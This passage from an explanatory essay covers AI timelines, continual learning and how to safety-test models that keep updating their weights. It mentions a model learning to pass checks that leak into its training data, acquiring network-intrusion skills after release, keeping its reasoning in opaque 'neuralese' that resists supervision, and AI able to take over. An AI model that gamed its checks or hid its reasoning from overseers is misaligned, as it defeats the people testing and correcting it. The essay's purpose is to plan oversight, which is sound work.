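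A late solution could therefore be more disruptive than an early one, because far more chips would be ready to run it. Forethought instead expects that if AI research is automated later, progress afterward will be slower. One reason is that if every improvement up to then has been hard to make, the next ones will probably be hard too. Another is that software is the fastest route to rapid improvement, and companies will probably be able to automate work on software before chip design and manufacturing.

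Which effect is stronger depends on why AGI was late. If Karpathy is right that AI has many separate weaknesses, developers will probably fix them one at a time, and AI will improve gradually. If only continual learning is missing, one discovery could let developers put a very large number of capable AI workers to use within months.

### Testing models that keep changing

Safety tests apply to one exact set of weights, so their results would start to go out of date as soon as a model changed its weights while in use. If millions of people relied on such models, retesting every model would be impractical.

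Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, each with a separate version of the model that updates every week. That makes 520,000 new versions a year, too many for a full safety review of each one. The company could test a random sample. But if one version in a thousand had a dangerous fault, it would have to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, and all of the versions would change again by the following week.

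The company would therefore need to test how the model learns, as well as what it can do at release. For example, a new model might be unable to break into a computer network, then learn how while working for a security firm. A test at release would miss this. Before release, the developer could give copies of the model months of simulated work, some of it for dishonest clients, and then repeat the safety tests. This would take longer and cost more than current testing, and the simulations might leave out whatever causes trouble in real work.

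After release, the developer could run a short set of checks on every update and restore the previous weights if the model failed. It would have to keep the checks out of the training data, or the model might learn to pass them. It could also limit how far each update moves the weights. But the experiments with elastic weight consolidation showed that protecting old behaviour makes it harder to learn new things, so making the model safer this way might also slow its learning.

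Pooling would make mistakes more serious, because a bad habit learned from one customer could spread to every copy. In Millidge's version, agents would return their lessons to a central model in batches, so the developer could test each batch before it reached anyone else. The developer would not have that opportunity if all copies updated one another continuously.

It also matters where the model stores what it has learned. An inspector can read an AI accountant's notebook and delete a bad instruction, but nobody can reliably read a lesson stored as changes to billions of weights. In a comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt raises a third possibility, that better continual learning might come from in-context learning combined with "neuralese", in which a model keeps its thoughts as strings of numbers instead of words. This method might be one of the hardest to supervise, and Greenblatt thinks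 it would greatly increase the risk that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Even if early versions of continual learning work badly, testers can practise on them. Patel expects plenty of warning before anyone fully solves continual learning. But if a company developed it for its own research before selling it, people outside the company would get less warning.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

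In the invented example, someone who gives even odds that continual learning is necessary should, after the four-year slip, still expect a one-in-six chance of AGI in 2028 and a one-in-six chance that it won't arrive until 2044. Doubt about continual learning is therefore a reason to prepare for a wide range of dates rather than plan only for one later date.

Toby Ord makes a more general case for this in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). He forecasts "transformative AI", by which he roughly means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years ahead. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. He also points out that forecasters known for early dates are very uncertain. At the time, Kokotajlo's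 forecast for AI at the level of top experts implied a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

Ord warns governments against choosing whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the volcano probably won't erupt. Governments also can't wait for forecasters to agree, since that may not happen until AI is already transforming the world. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival, and that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that need five years or more.

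He gives the example of a book, which might take five years to be written, get published and have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduced the book's expected value by only 20%. More generally, if p is the chance that AI arrives first, a long project has to be at least 1/(1 − p) times as valuable as the best quick alternative to be worth choosing, assuming the quick project always finishes in time. That is 1.25 times as valuable if p is 20%, twice at 50% and five times at 80%.

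This makes Ord's advice sensitive to the forecasts of November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, and the chance by the end of 2031 must be higher. Someone who accepts their forecast should drop many of the five-year projects that looked sensible in March. A few could still be worth starting, because a successful new research field or international treaty might be worth far more than five times the most a person could achieve in a year.

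Another objection concerns Ord's definition of a transformation. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* points out that his examples, such as AI being able to take over or making half of all people permanently unemployable, could happen at very different times. People might also argue for years about whether either had happened. Ord accepts this but replies that he wants to know when it will be too late for preparations to help. A precise test, such as whether AI could do 99% of remote jobs, would be easier to judge but would not answer that question.

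A different commenter agrees that the range is wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on early dates, because fewer people will have time to help if AI arrives soon, the danger is probably greater, and plans are easier to make for a world that resembles the present one. Forethought's note on short timelines responds that a later date gives people more time to build up resources. It estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, growth at those rates would make it two to six times as large. The note concludes that researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on early dates, while donors may achieve more by planning for somewhat later ones.

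The same commenter expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AI is late, and thinks that work aimed at late dates tends to be less useful if AI is early. Much technical work does remain useful. A good method for testing models that learn on the job, for example, would be useful in both 2027 and 2037. This is less true of careers. A student who gives up a doctorate to work on an urgent problem can't easily recover those years if AGI takes until 2040, and by then her country might need the expertise she gave up more than it needed one more person working on the problem in 2027.
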